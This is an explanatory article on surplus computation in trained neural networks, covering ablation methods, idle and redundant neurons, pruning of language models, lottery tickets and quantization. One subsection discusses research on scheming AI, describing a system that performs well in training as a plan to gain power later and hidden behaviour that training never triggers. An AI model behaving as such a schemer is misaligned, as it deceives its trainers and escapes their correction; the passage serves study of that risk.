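# Redundant, vestigial and self-repairing circuits in trained neural networks

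## What counts as unnecessary computation in a trained network?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the network performs well on examples. Researchers who examine trained networks repeatedly find weights they can delete with little effect on performance, units that never switch on, units that copy one another, and units that take over when a neighbouring unit is destroyed. The literature calls all of this redundancy or excess capacity, but these are quite different things. A unit that never switches on wastes little more than storage space, whereas one that runs on every input and contributes nothing useful takes up capacity the network could have used for something else.

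### The parts of a network

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A layer is a set of neurons working in parallel, and stacked layers of this kind form a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

Large language models use the transformer architecture. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each transformer layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP, which works on each position separately. Heads and MLPs read from the residual stream and add their outputs to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every possible next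 token. Because the components' outputs are added together, an experimenter can delete one component's output and still run the rest of the model. A circuit is a set of components that together cause a particular behaviour.

Training uses a measure of error called the loss, which is high when the network's outputs on the training data are bad. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Gradient descent shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, even when this doesn't lower the loss.

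### Three ways to remove a part

Researchers usually study what a component does by ablating it, which means replacing its output with something uninformative and measuring what changes. The choice of replacement affects the result. Write A(x) for the component's output on input x. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines zero ablation as replacing A(x) with 0, mean ablation as replacing it with the average of A over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation as replacing it with A(x′), the component's output on another input x′ drawn independently.

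*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into an average part and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both. Mean ablation and resampling keep the average, but mean ablation removes the variation and resampling replaces it with the variation from another input. If the head outputs a single number with mean μ and variance σ², the expected squared disturbance is μ² + σ² under zero ablation, σ² under mean ablation and 2σ² under resampling.

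So a head that adds 100 to the residual stream on every input looks vital under zero ablation, but ablating it has no effect under the other two methods. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) uses this example to justify mean ablation, then applies that method to the first-layer heads of a small transformer. The mean squared error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which is presented as a sign that the heads' outputs hardly depend on their inputs. That seems fair because the error stayed small in absolute terms, though it doubled.

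Zero ablation has a second problem. Later components developed around the normal contents of the residual stream, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for them. Zeroing an irrelevant component can therefore disrupt a relevant one in a later layer. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that, as a result, the submodel extracted under zero ablation had to keep more components to perform well. Different methods can still agree on which part matters most. When *Beyond Importance* (2026) tested factual recall in GPT-2 small, an early language model, the first layer's MLP ranked first under zero ablation, mean ablation and a swap between inputs, although the size of the measured effects depended on the method. A claim that some share of a network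 is removable therefore means little unless we know what the experimenters replaced it with.

Even if removing a part of a network severely damages an ability, this does not prove that the part is needed for that ability. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra gives the example of a neuron whose removal makes a model bad at French. The neuron may interact strongly with the rest of the model, so that removing it causes many kinds of damage.

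### Four different claims

A component is *idle* if it has no effect on the output for the inputs under consideration. It is *redundant* if it has an effect but other components can compensate when it is removed. It is *quantizable* if its weights can be stored with fewer bits, and therefore less precision, without harm. It is *vestigial* if it was useful at an earlier stage of training and remains although it is not needed for the current objective.

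A network with two neurons is enough to distinguish these claims. Each neuron has an incoming weight w, a bias b and an outgoing weight a, so it contributes a · max(0, wx + b). The training inputs are x = 0, 1 and 2. The table gives a constructed case for each claim, as applied to the second neuron.

| Claim that holds | Neuron 1 (w, b, a) | Neuron 2 (w, b, a) | Target | Output | Output without neuron 2 | Output with all weights rounded to whole numbers |
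|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1, 0, 1 | 0.6, −1.4, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Redundant | 1, 0, 0.5 | 1, 0, 0.5 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 2, 4 (halves rounded up) |
| Cheaply storable | 1, 0, 1.01 | 1, −1, −2.02 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1.01, 0 | 0, 1.01, 2.02 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Vestigial | 1, 0, 1 | 1, −1, −0.6 | 0, 1, 2 (earlier 0, 1, 0) | 0, 1, 1.4 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1 |

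The idle neuron's sum is negative at all three inputs, so the ReLU returns zero and deleting the neuron changes nothing. It does no work that the other neuron would need to take over, and if it has been inactive since its random initialization, it isn't left over from an earlier function either. Rounding the weights is not safe, because the coarser values switch the neuron on at x = 2. Even without rounding, the neuron contributes 0.4 at x = 3, which is outside these three inputs.

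In the redundant case, each neuron contributes half the output, so removing one halves it. Doubling the other neuron's outgoing weight restores the full output. If the task were only to determine whether x is above zero, the halved output would be good enough without any adjustment. Any claim of redundancy therefore depends on how the output is scored and on whether the rest of the network may be retrained after the removal.

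The third network needs both its neurons because its target rises and then falls, and a single ReLU neuron can only do one or the other. But rounding the network's weights to whole numbers slightly improves the fit.

For the vestigial case, suppose the network first learned the target 0, 1, 0, with an outgoing weight of −2 on the second neuron. The target then changed to 0, 1, 2. For simplicity, suppose training adjusted only that weight and stopped when it reached −0.6. The neuron is active and harmful, and deleting it gives a perfect fit. Ablation could not distinguish it from a neuron that was badly trained from the start. Calling a part vestigial is a claim about its history, so the evidence has to come from copies of the network saved during training. *Interpretability Creationism* gives a reason to expect such leftovers in language models: early in training, the models behave much like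 n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it, and they show more linguistic patterns only later.

### Surplus that shows up only in groups

The mathematical literature also classifies surplus computation, mostly for small networks and for exact rather than approximate cases. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways to add neurons to a network without changing the function it computes: copy a neuron and split its outgoing weight among the copies, add a neuron that never activates, or add one that activates but has outgoing weights of zero. *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) gives the conditions under which every hidden neuron is used. Each must receive a non-zero input, produce a non-zero output and not be a copy of a neighbour.

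A copy here is any neuron whose incoming weights are proportional to a neighbour's, whatever its outgoing weights. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) describes a kind of surplus in which added neurons cancel one another. For example, two added neurons might have the same incoming weights and exactly opposite outgoing weights. Both may fire strongly on every input, but their contributions cancel. Deleting either one alone changes the output, perhaps badly, but deleting both does not. An experimenter who ablates one neuron at a time would therefore record both as important.

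This sort of computation can also dominate what an observer sees inside a network. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) started with a two-neuron network that had learned XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They added a neuron with no outgoing weight, duplicated it and rescaled the copies, which left the network's function unchanged. But the pattern of internal activity, measured by how similarly the hidden neurons respond to different inputs, became more like that of a network that computes a different function to solve XOR.

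Language models also seem to contain parts that affect the output but only do harm. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* distinguishes a connection's *effectiveness*, which is how much it moves the output, from its *helpfulness*, which is how much the loss would rise without it. In a one-layer transformer, the largest direct connection from the token "IN" to the next-token scores raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that connection changes the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. This probably happens because the model compresses many connections into a narrow residual stream, and some come out large by accident.

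The same work found that removing the least effective 70 percent of connections raised the language-model loss by only 0.01 nats, the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms. These connections are "virtual weights", obtained by multiplying out every route between two units, which expands 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million. The remaining 30 percent still outnumber the original parameters by more than thirty to one, so we can infer little from this result about how many stored weights could be deleted.

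Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Skip-It?*, call a layer redundant when it acts as the identity, passing on what it received. This can be confusing, because such a layer is idle in the vocabulary above. They also distinguish a small change in the model's internal vectors from a small change in its performance on a task. The first implies the second only under added assumptions, roughly that the best available prediction does not change sharply when the vectors change slightly.

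### Why the loss does not remove an idle part

Let the training loss be the average error over n examples,

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where θ stands for all the weights, f for the network's output and ℓ for the error on one example. By the chain rule, the gradient for a single weight θₖ is

∂L/∂θₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ′(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) · ∂f(xᵢ; θ)/∂θₖ,

with ℓ′ the rate at which the error changes as the output changes. Suppose that small changes to θₖ leave the output the same on every training example. Then the last factor is zero in every term and so is the whole sum. Gradient descent updates the weight by subtracting a multiple of zero. The loss provides no force to remove the component, and equally none to preserve it.

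The idle neuron in the table meets this condition for all three of its weights. Its ReLU is flat around each training input, so moving w or b slightly has no effect, and its output is zero, so changing a has no effect either. *Why Learning of Large-Scale Neural Networks Behaves Like Convex Optimization* (2019) concludes that gradient descent cannot revive a neuron that is dead on every possible input. In a deep network, a neuron that is silent only on the training data may still recover, because the layers below it keep changing and could produce inputs that switch it on. Weight decay also acts on the neuron, because decay does not depend on the loss.

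The condition is stricter than "removing the part changes nothing", and Fukumizu and colleagues note that their inactive constructions do not in general make the gradient zero. Take the target 0, 1, 0 again, with neuron 1 at (1, 0, 1) and neuron 2 at (1, −1, 0). Ablating neuron 2 has no effect because its outgoing weight is zero. But the neuron fires at x = 2, where the network outputs 2 instead of 0. With half the squared error as ℓ, the gradient for that outgoing weight is 2/3, so gradient descent immediately pushes the weight below zero, towards the −2 at which the fit would be perfect. Ablation does not measure this opportunity cost, which is the performance lost because the network's capacity is not doing something more useful.

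Exact copies fall somewhere in between. *Why Learning of Large-Scale Neural Networks Behaves Like Convex Optimization* observes that two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients and so remain identical. But Fukumizu and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a ReLU network made by copying a neuron in a well-fitted smaller one is at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions. If the copies differ even slightly, training can then drive them further apart until they compute different functions.

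### Why scheming research cares

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls an AI system a "schemer" if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer has to work out that good performance serves its long-term goal and keep checking whether the time to act has come. A system that pursues the trained goal directly can skip both steps, so some people expect training to select against schemers. Carlsmith's rough illustration puts the first step at about 0.1 percent of the model's computation, and he allows that a difference this small could get lost in the noise. He calls the amount of inefficiency that training tolerates "slack". A network full of dead neurons and duplicates suggests plenty of slack, but the zero-gradient result gives that inference only limited support, because reasoning that runs during training and shapes the model's answers is not idle. The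 result applies more directly to the worry in *Training Trace Priors* about hidden behaviour that no training input ever triggers. If the circuits for that behaviour stay inactive throughout training, the loss produces no gradient to change them.

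## How many weights can be removed, and what do lottery tickets show?

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained network. Most pruning research on language models removes individual weights. A program scores every weight by how much the network's error would probably rise without it, sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero and measures the error again. Researchers may then retrain the remaining weights while the deleted ones stay at zero, and may repeat the whole cycle many times. The share of weights at zero is the network's sparsity, and a network with no deletions is called dense.

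Structured pruning deletes whole neurons, attention heads or layers rather than individual weights. Ordinary hardware can benefit more easily from the smaller matrices, but quality usually suffers more, because removing a mediocre neuron also removes its useful weights.

### How a program chooses which weights to delete

The simplest way to score a weight for pruning is by its size, |w|. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights on the assumption that they have little effect on the output, but this assumption fails when a small weight multiplies a large input.

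Optimal Brain Damage, which LeCun, Denker and Solla published in 1989, estimates the effect on the loss directly. A small change Δw in the weights changes the loss by about

ΔL ≈ Σᵢ gᵢΔwᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ HᵢⱼΔwᵢΔwⱼ,

where gᵢ is the gradient for weight i and H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the loss. In a fully trained network the gradient should be close to zero, so the first sum drops out. Deleting weight i means Δwᵢ = −wᵢ. If we also ignore interactions between weights, the expected rise in the loss is

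sᵢ = ½ Hᵢᵢwᵢ².

A large weight can be safe to delete if the loss is nearly flat in its direction. Calculating the Hessian for billions of weights takes too much compute, so in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead use a running average of squared gradients, which the training algorithm already keeps.

A pruning method that ignores interactions between neurons makes deleting a duplicate look harmful, although the program can add the deleted neuron's outgoing weights to those of the remaining copy. Srinivas and Babu (2015) built a pruning method on this merger in *Data-free Parameter Pruning for Deep Neural Networks*. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, they removed 420 of the 500 neurons in the largest layer, and accuracy fell only from 99.06 to 98.35 percent. When they left out the merging step on another small task, the method failed completely.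 These results are now mainly of historical interest.

Two methods from 2023, Wanda and SparseGPT, remain the usual baselines for pruning language models. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that methods of this type work one layer at a time. They run sample text through the model and look for a sparse weight matrix Ŵ that keeps ‖(W − Ŵ)X‖² small, where W is the original matrix and X holds the layer's inputs. Wanda scores each weight by |wⱼ| · ‖xⱼ‖, its absolute value times the L2 norm of its input over the sample. SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights to compensate for each deletion. Its score, wⱼ² / [(XXᵀ)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ, is the error that remains after the best such adjustment.

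A neuron with two weights and two sample inputs is enough to make the methods disagree.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 2 | 1 |
| Its input on the two samples | 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 3 |
| Norm of that input | 0.5 | 5 |
| Magnitude score | 2 | 1 |
| Wanda score | 1 | 5 |
| Squared output error after deletion | 1 | 25 |
| The same, after refitting the other weight | 0.08 | 1.96 |

Magnitude pruning deletes weight 2, which causes an error of 25, while Wanda deletes weight 1, which causes an error of only 1. Wanda's scores are the square roots of these errors. This relationship holds for any linear layer, so Wanda ranks the weights of one neuron exactly as Optimal Brain Damage would if the loss were the neuron's output error.

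Refitting the remaining weight reduces the error caused by pruning. After Wanda's deletion, raising weight 2 from 1 to 1.192 cuts the error to about 0.08. Even magnitude pruning's bad choice becomes tolerable if weight 1 is raised from 2 to 11.6. Both inputs are positive on both samples, so either weight can partly compensate for the loss of the other.

### How sparse can a language model become?

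Pruning studies mostly report perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026), Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, has a perplexity of 5.47 on Wikipedia text before pruning. Pruning it with Wanda, without retraining, raises this to 6.92 at 50 percent sparsity, 10.79 at 60 percent, 77.08 at 70 percent and 2,226 at 80 percent. The model goes from slightly worse to useless over a fairly narrow range of sparsity.

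Even at 50 percent sparsity, "slightly worse" may understate the loss. *AutoAssumption* (2026) reports the accuracy of the older LLaMA-7B on seven tests of reading, common sense and school science. The dense model averages 60.4 percent, compared with 55.2 after Wanda and 48.2 after magnitude pruning. Guessing would average about 36 percent, since three of the tests offer two options and the other four mostly offer four. Wanda at 50 percent sparsity therefore removes about a fifth of the model's accuracy above chance.

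The pattern of the deletions also matters. Some chips run faster if exactly two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, which is also 50 percent sparsity but leaves much less choice of which weights to remove. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025), pruning Llama-3-8B with Wanda raised its perplexity from 5.83 to 21.58 under this rule, and to 8.96 without it.

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Frontier*, attribute the collapse in performance after 50 or 60 percent sparsity to the layer-by-layer objective, which prunes each layer to reproduce its original output. Each pruned layer does this slightly wrongly, and the errors compound through the network. The best sparse model also need not reproduce the dense model's intermediate outputs. Their method, ELSA, trains the whole model on its real loss while pulling it towards a sparse solution, and it remains stable at 90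 percent sparsity.

Jang and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, went further with simpler methods. They used the Optimal Brain Damage score, raised the sparsity gradually, and kept training throughout. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B, measured by perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on the same seven tests.

| Sparsity | Perplexity, SparseGPT only | Perplexity, SparseGPT then retraining | Perplexity, gradual pruning with training | Accuracy, gradual pruning with training |
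|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.47 | 5.47 | 5.47 | 59.7% |
| 70% | 26.02 | 7.74 | 7.52 | 52.1% |
| 90% | 1,514 | 13.41 | 11.60 | 42.3% |
| 95% | 5,619 | 18.75 | 13.48 | 39.7% |
| 99% | numerical failure | 35.53 | 19.67 | 37.8% |

Measured by perplexity, a model with 99 percent of its weights removed still predicts text far better than SparseGPT's result at 70 percent sparsity would lead one to expect. The accuracy results are much less impressive. The model loses about a third of its margin over guessing at 70 percent sparsity, nearly three quarters at 90 percent, and almost all of it at 99 percent. Jang and colleagues also report 38.5 percent accuracy for ELSA at 90 percent sparsity, which makes it hard to accept the claim by Lee and colleagues that their models keep "high model fidelity" at that level.

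The amount of retraining matters too. SparseGPT takes a quarter of an hour on one GPU, whereas the gradual runs used 524 million tokens of text and took about ten hours on four GPUs. At 95 percent sparsity, perplexity was 24.34 with 67 million tokens and 13.48 with 524 million. Nobody has shown where more retraining stops helping, so any figure for the maximum sparsity applies only to a given amount of retraining.

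Larger models seem to lose less accuracy when the same share of their structures is removed. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), removing 20 percent of Qwen3-32B's structures lowered its average accuracy from 72.12 to 71.09, while the same cut lowered Qwen3-4B's from 65.38 to 62.99. None of the pruned models discussed here has more than about 32 billion weights, so extending the trend to the largest commercial models would be a guess.

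### Which abilities fail first?

A pruned model can have low perplexity and still be much worse at tasks that require long, correct answers. Jang and colleagues tested a pruned Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Its score fell from 87.64 percent to 28.05 at 70 percent sparsity and 2.35 at 90 percent. On NQ-Open, which asks for short facts, the score fell less steeply, from 25.9 to 14.4 and then 5.6. In one sample answer, the model at 70 percent sparsity correctly worked out a worker's hourly overtime rate, but added only one hour of overtime to her pay when she had worked five.

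*You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) found a similar order in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. The experiments reduced the number of experts used per token without deleting any. When Qwen3-30B-A3B used two experts per token instead of eight, it kept 60.4 percent of its original score on knowledge questions but only 13.5 percent on maths and code. With six experts, however, the knowledge score fell slightly more than the maths and code scores. The proposed explanation for the larger losses in maths and code with two experts is that a derivation or a program depends on many sequential steps, so small errors have more chances to spoil the answer.

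Multiple-choice tests exaggerate this contrast, because a model that no longer works still scores well above zero by guessing. Guessing can't explain all of the contrast, since NQ-Open has no answer options and its scores still declined more slowly than GSM8K's.

In models trained to follow instructions, pruning can damage that ability before it does similar damage to knowledge and reasoning. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, removed attention heads and MLP channels from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At 30 percent sparsity, its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, had fallen from 0.74 to 0.41, and it had largely lost the ability to produce correctly structured data. At 50 percent, it still kept over half its original accuracy on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Salim and colleagues suspect that many apparent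 losses of knowledge are really failures to answer in the required form. Recovery training on general instructions helped more than training on maths problems, even on maths tests, but the gains were small and they ran each configuration only once.

Nguyen and colleagues found an even clearer case of a model keeping an ability while its score falls. They pruned models that write out long reasoning before answering, and looked at maths problems that the unpruned model had solved. As sparsity rose from 50 to 60 percent, the share of attempts that a seven-billion-weight model never finished rose from 3.8 to 16.8 percent, while the share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5 to 5.4 percent. About 41 percent of the unfinished attempts at 60 percent sparsity already contained the right answer, typically in the first seventh of the text, but the model kept writing and often fell into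 a loop.

Raising the limit from about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens left accuracy nearly unchanged. When the experimenters gave the pruned model the dense model's reasoning up to the point where the dense model stopped, the pruned model gave the stopping marker a probability above 0.92, so pruning had not removed its ability to stop. At 70 percent sparsity this probability fell to about 0.04, so heavier pruning does damage the stopping signal itself. At moderate sparsity, the experimenters could recover some of the lost accuracy by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream, without changing any weights. As with Saphra's French neuron, a failed test after a deletion is poor evidence that the deleted part contained the ability.

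Retraining can also change the order in which abilities fail. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Gradually Compacting Large Language Models for Reasoning Like a Boiling Frog*, alternated small cuts to neurons and layers with training on maths. They reduced Gemma2-9B to about five billion weights, and its GSM8K score went from 70.0 to 70.6 percent. They also reduced Llama3-8B to five billion, and its score fell from 54.7 to 52.5 percent. Maths therefore need not be the first ability to fail if the remaining weights are trained on it. But the result is weak evidence about the original model, because the smaller network may have relearned during training what the larger one could already do.

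### Lottery tickets

All these experiments prune a network that has already learned. In 2019, Frankle and Carbin asked whether a sparse network could have learned the task from the start. As Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) summarise it in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, their lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a dense, randomly initialised network contains a smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone, in at most the same number of steps. To find such a subnetwork, or "winning ticket":

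1. Give a dense network random weights θ₀ and save a copy.
2. Train the whole network.
3. Delete the smallest trained weights. Record the choice as a mask m, with 1 for each survivor and 0 for each deletion.
4. Rewind the survivors to their saved values, which gives the sparse network m ⊙ θ₀ (each starting weight times its mask entry).
5. Train this sparse network, keeping the deleted weights at zero.

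Researchers usually go round this loop several times and delete a modest share each time.

In their original experiments on small image classifiers, Frankle and Carbin found tickets that performed as well as the full network with less than 10 to 20 percent of its weights. When they kept a ticket's connections but gave them new random starting weights, the sparse network did much worse. The ticket therefore depended on its starting weights as well as its pattern of connections.

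In larger networks, rewinding the surviving weights to their initial values often failed. Researchers found tickets again when they rewound those weights to a checkpoint saved after a short period of dense training. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, note that this weakens the picture of a ticket as a lucky draw of initial weights. Early dense training seems to move the whole network to a point from which a sparse part of it can continue training alone. In these networks, the weights that the ticket leaves out helped determine its starting values.

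A stronger version of the hypothesis drops step 5. It holds that a large enough random network already contains a subnetwork that performs the task, so a search over masks can find it without changing the surviving weights from their random values. Experiments in 2019 and 2020 found such subnetworks, and theorists proved that they exist if the random network is large enough. This works because, given enough random numbers, some selection of them will add up to nearly any value we want.

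But choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of learning. There are C(n, n/4) masks that keep a quarter of n weights, so specifying one takes about 0.81 bits for each of the n weights. The learned information is in the choice of weights instead of their values. The strong version therefore shows that a network can do without trained values, not that it can do without training.

Bebchuk and Shavit studied what a mask preserves, if not the weights' values, in a network small enough to interpret directly. The network had to report whether all four inputs in any of several groups were on, and most of their examples have 16 or 32 hidden neurons. After training, a neuron that detects a group has positive effective weights on all four of that group's inputs. They could therefore measure how far each neuron's initial weights were from any such pattern.

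The winning tickets corresponded to parts of the network that were already close to a useful pattern at initialisation. Training completed some of these patterns and abandoned others, especially on neurons that already served many groups. When the sparse network was trained alone, it often rebuilt the same kind of detector on a different neuron. So the ticket preserved workable starting points, from which training could reach several arrangements with similar accuracy.

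In one run from this study, the dense network reached an accuracy of 0.978. With only the largest quarter of its trained weights, it scored 0.725. Applying the same mask to the random starting weights gave 0.856 before any sparse training, and training those weights raised the accuracy to 0.963. In this run, the mask was better at selecting a good starting point for training than at preserving the trained solution. Bebchuk and Shavit say that their account covers small networks computing Boolean formulas, and that extending it to large models still requires research.

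### Training one percent of a pretrained model

After learning to predict text, language models usually go through further training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, asked how many parameters this stage needs to change. They chose 1 percent of the parameters at random, froze the rest at their pretrained values and trained as usual, except that the learning rate was a hundred times higher.

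Training only a random selection of parameters matched or exceeded training the full model for nearly all the selections tested, 20 on maths problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 20 on maths and a name-sorting task with smaller Qwen2.5 models. Performance held up reasonably well down to 0.05 percent of the parameters and fell sharply at about 0.01 percent, or some 49,000 parameters in the half-billion-parameter models. Random selection also beat training only the first or only the last layer. However, runs that trained only the selected parameters collapsed more often, and the smallest selections needed the highest learning rates.

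Adewuyi and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model contains many winning tickets rather than one. In their experiment, the choice of parameters made very little difference to the results. They emphasise that any two successful selections overlapped very little, with a Jaccard similarity (shared parameters divided by all parameters in either selection) of about 0.005. But two random selections of 1 percent of the parameters would overlap by about that much, so the low overlap follows from the experiment's design.

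Their explanation is that each step of this training changes the model's behaviour only slightly and in few independent directions. If each direction is spread thinly over a huge number of parameters, a random sample of parameters can reproduce most of the change. They measured about 44 important directions on the sorting task, which fits the general idea but doesn't explain why performance falls sharply when tens of thousands of parameters are still trainable.

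Calling these selections "tickets" can be seriously misleading, because Frankle and Carbin's sparse network has no other weights, whereas the frozen 99 percent here takes part in every computation and contains everything the model learned in pretraining. When Jang and colleagues deleted 99 percent of the weights of Qwen3-8B and retrained the rest on text, its GSM8K score was 2.12 percent. The two experiments use different models and training, but the contrast is large enough to show that a model may need a great many parameters to be present when it acquires a new skill, even if few of them need to change.

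### Were the deleted weights ever needed?

The weights removed at high sparsity were redundant, in the sense that they did work but the remaining weights could learn to do much of it. SparseGPT's 90 percent sparse Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 1,514, and retraining the remaining weights reduced it to 13.41. If the deleted weights had done nothing, removing them would have caused no damage to repair. The small Boolean network showed the same pattern, falling from 0.978 to 0.725 before the sparse retraining.

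Other weights may matter for finding a solution but not for running it. Jang and colleagues tested this fairly directly by comparing their gradual schedule with a version that made all its deletions at the start, using the same score and training budget. At 90 percent sparsity, the gradual version reached a perplexity of 11.60 and the abrupt one 14.11. Both final networks had the same number of weights, but the gradually pruned one performed better after having many extra weights for part of its training.

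Part of this advantage could come from choosing better which weights to keep, because the gradual method rescores the weights as it prunes. Salim and colleagues found that pruning does change these scores. The rank correlation between the importance of surviving structures before and after pruning was at least 0.95 at 10 percent sparsity, but between 0.69 and 0.77 at 50 percent. So the weights that were later removed were useful during training, but they may have helped the network learn or may only have allowed more time for a better selection.

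Large models pruned to roughly the size of small dense ones can also outperform them, which suggests that the removed weights were useful at some point. Jang and colleagues pruned OPT-1.3B by 90.5 percent, leaving roughly as many weights as the dense OPT-125M has. The pruned model's perplexity was 25.23, against 27.60 for the small one. Qwen2.5-1.5B at 67 percent sparsity also beat the dense Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a perplexity of 12.03 against 12.87. This is weak evidence at best, because the margins are narrow and the sparse models benefited from additional training after their release.

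A winning lottery ticket learns without the network's other weights, but the standard procedure for finding one trains the full network first and uses the result to decide which weights belong to the ticket. Jeffares and van der Schaar report that this procedure is very sensitive to training settings, and that despite considerable effort, researchers have made only limited progress towards a practical method for identifying tickets in advance. Some later methods can choose the weights early in training, so the full network may not have to finish training, but they still start with the full network.

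A ticket therefore shows that a small network could have learned the task from the right starting weights, but not how to find those weights without the large network. Like most lottery tickets, most of the extra weights turn out to be worthless, but we can't conclude that starting with a small network would have worked just as well.

Weight counts are also a poor measure of surplus computation. A neuron with half of its incoming weights set to zero still adds up its remaining inputs and passes on the result, so a network at 50 percent sparsity may run every circuit that the dense network ran, with each step slightly less exact. Conversely, a circuit that contributes nothing to the current task might depend on large weights with large inputs, which magnitude pruning and Wanda would both keep.

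## How much numerical precision can a model lose?

Unlike pruning, quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. Developers usually train language models with 16 bits per weight, which allow 65,536 different values, whereas 4 bits allow only 16 values. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the weights' memory use by nearly three quarters. It can also speed up text generation, which is often limited by how fast weights move from memory to the processor.

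### Rounding five weights to 4 bits

Suppose a neuron has the weights 0.84, −0.50, 0.31, 0.05 and −0.20. Four bits can represent the whole numbers from −8 to 7. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner et al., 2024) describes a scheme that maps the largest absolute weight to 7, so neighbouring whole numbers represent values 0.84 / 7 = 0.12 apart. A program divides every weight by 0.12 and stores the result rounded to the nearest whole number. When the model runs, it multiplies each stored number by 0.12 to get an approximate weight back.

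| Original weight | Divided by 0.12 | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.84 | 0 |
| −0.50 | −4.17 | −4 | −0.48 | 0.02 |
| 0.31 | 2.58 | 3 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| −0.20 | −1.67 | −2 | −0.24 | −0.04 |

The squared errors add up to 0.0070, about 0.6 percent of the sum of the squared weights. Deleting the two smallest weights would give a squared error of 0.0425, six times as much. With 8 bits, the same procedure gives a spacing of 0.0066, so no weight would move by more than 0.0033.

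The effect of these rounding errors depends on the neuron's inputs. If all five are 1, the weighted sum changes only from 0.50 to 0.48, because the errors nearly cancel. If the last two inputs are −1 instead, the errors add up and the sum changes from 0.80 to 0.96. GPTQ, the method behind most of the results below, therefore uses sample text to choose rounded weights that keep each layer's output close to the original. SparseGPT takes a similar approach to pruning.

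A single large weight can also make the scale too coarse for the other weights. If the first weight were 8.4, the spacing would be 1.2 and the other four weights would all round to zero. Programs reduce this problem by giving each small group of weights, typically 128, its own scale.

### Rounding after training and during it

The example above is post-training quantization, which rounds the weights of a finished model. Quantization-aware training rounds the weights each time the network runs during training, so the network can adapt to the rounding. This doesn't reduce the compute needed for training, because the multiplications still use high-precision numbers. Low-precision training also rounds the activations, the intermediate numbers that pass through the network, so suitable hardware can do the multiplications with fewer bits.

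Kumar and colleagues found that training with less precise weights has roughly the same effect on the loss as training a smaller model. They describe the effective number of parameters as

N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P/γ)),

where N is the actual number of parameters, P the number of bits per weight and γ a fitted constant. The first few bits matter a lot and later ones hardly at all. When they extended the formula to activations and attention, they estimated that about 7 or 8 bits make the best use of a training budget. Going below 4 bits would require a model more than four times as large to reach the same loss.

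*Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 8-bit weights and activations as nearly lossless for finished models, but says that reducing both to 4 bits usually causes a significant drop in performance. Many people run models with 4-bit weights and keep the activations, which are harder to round, more precise, but this is not guaranteed to be safe. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 76 quantized configurations from five model families and found that models with the same number of bits ranged from nearly intact to severely damaged, depending on model size, rounding method and task.

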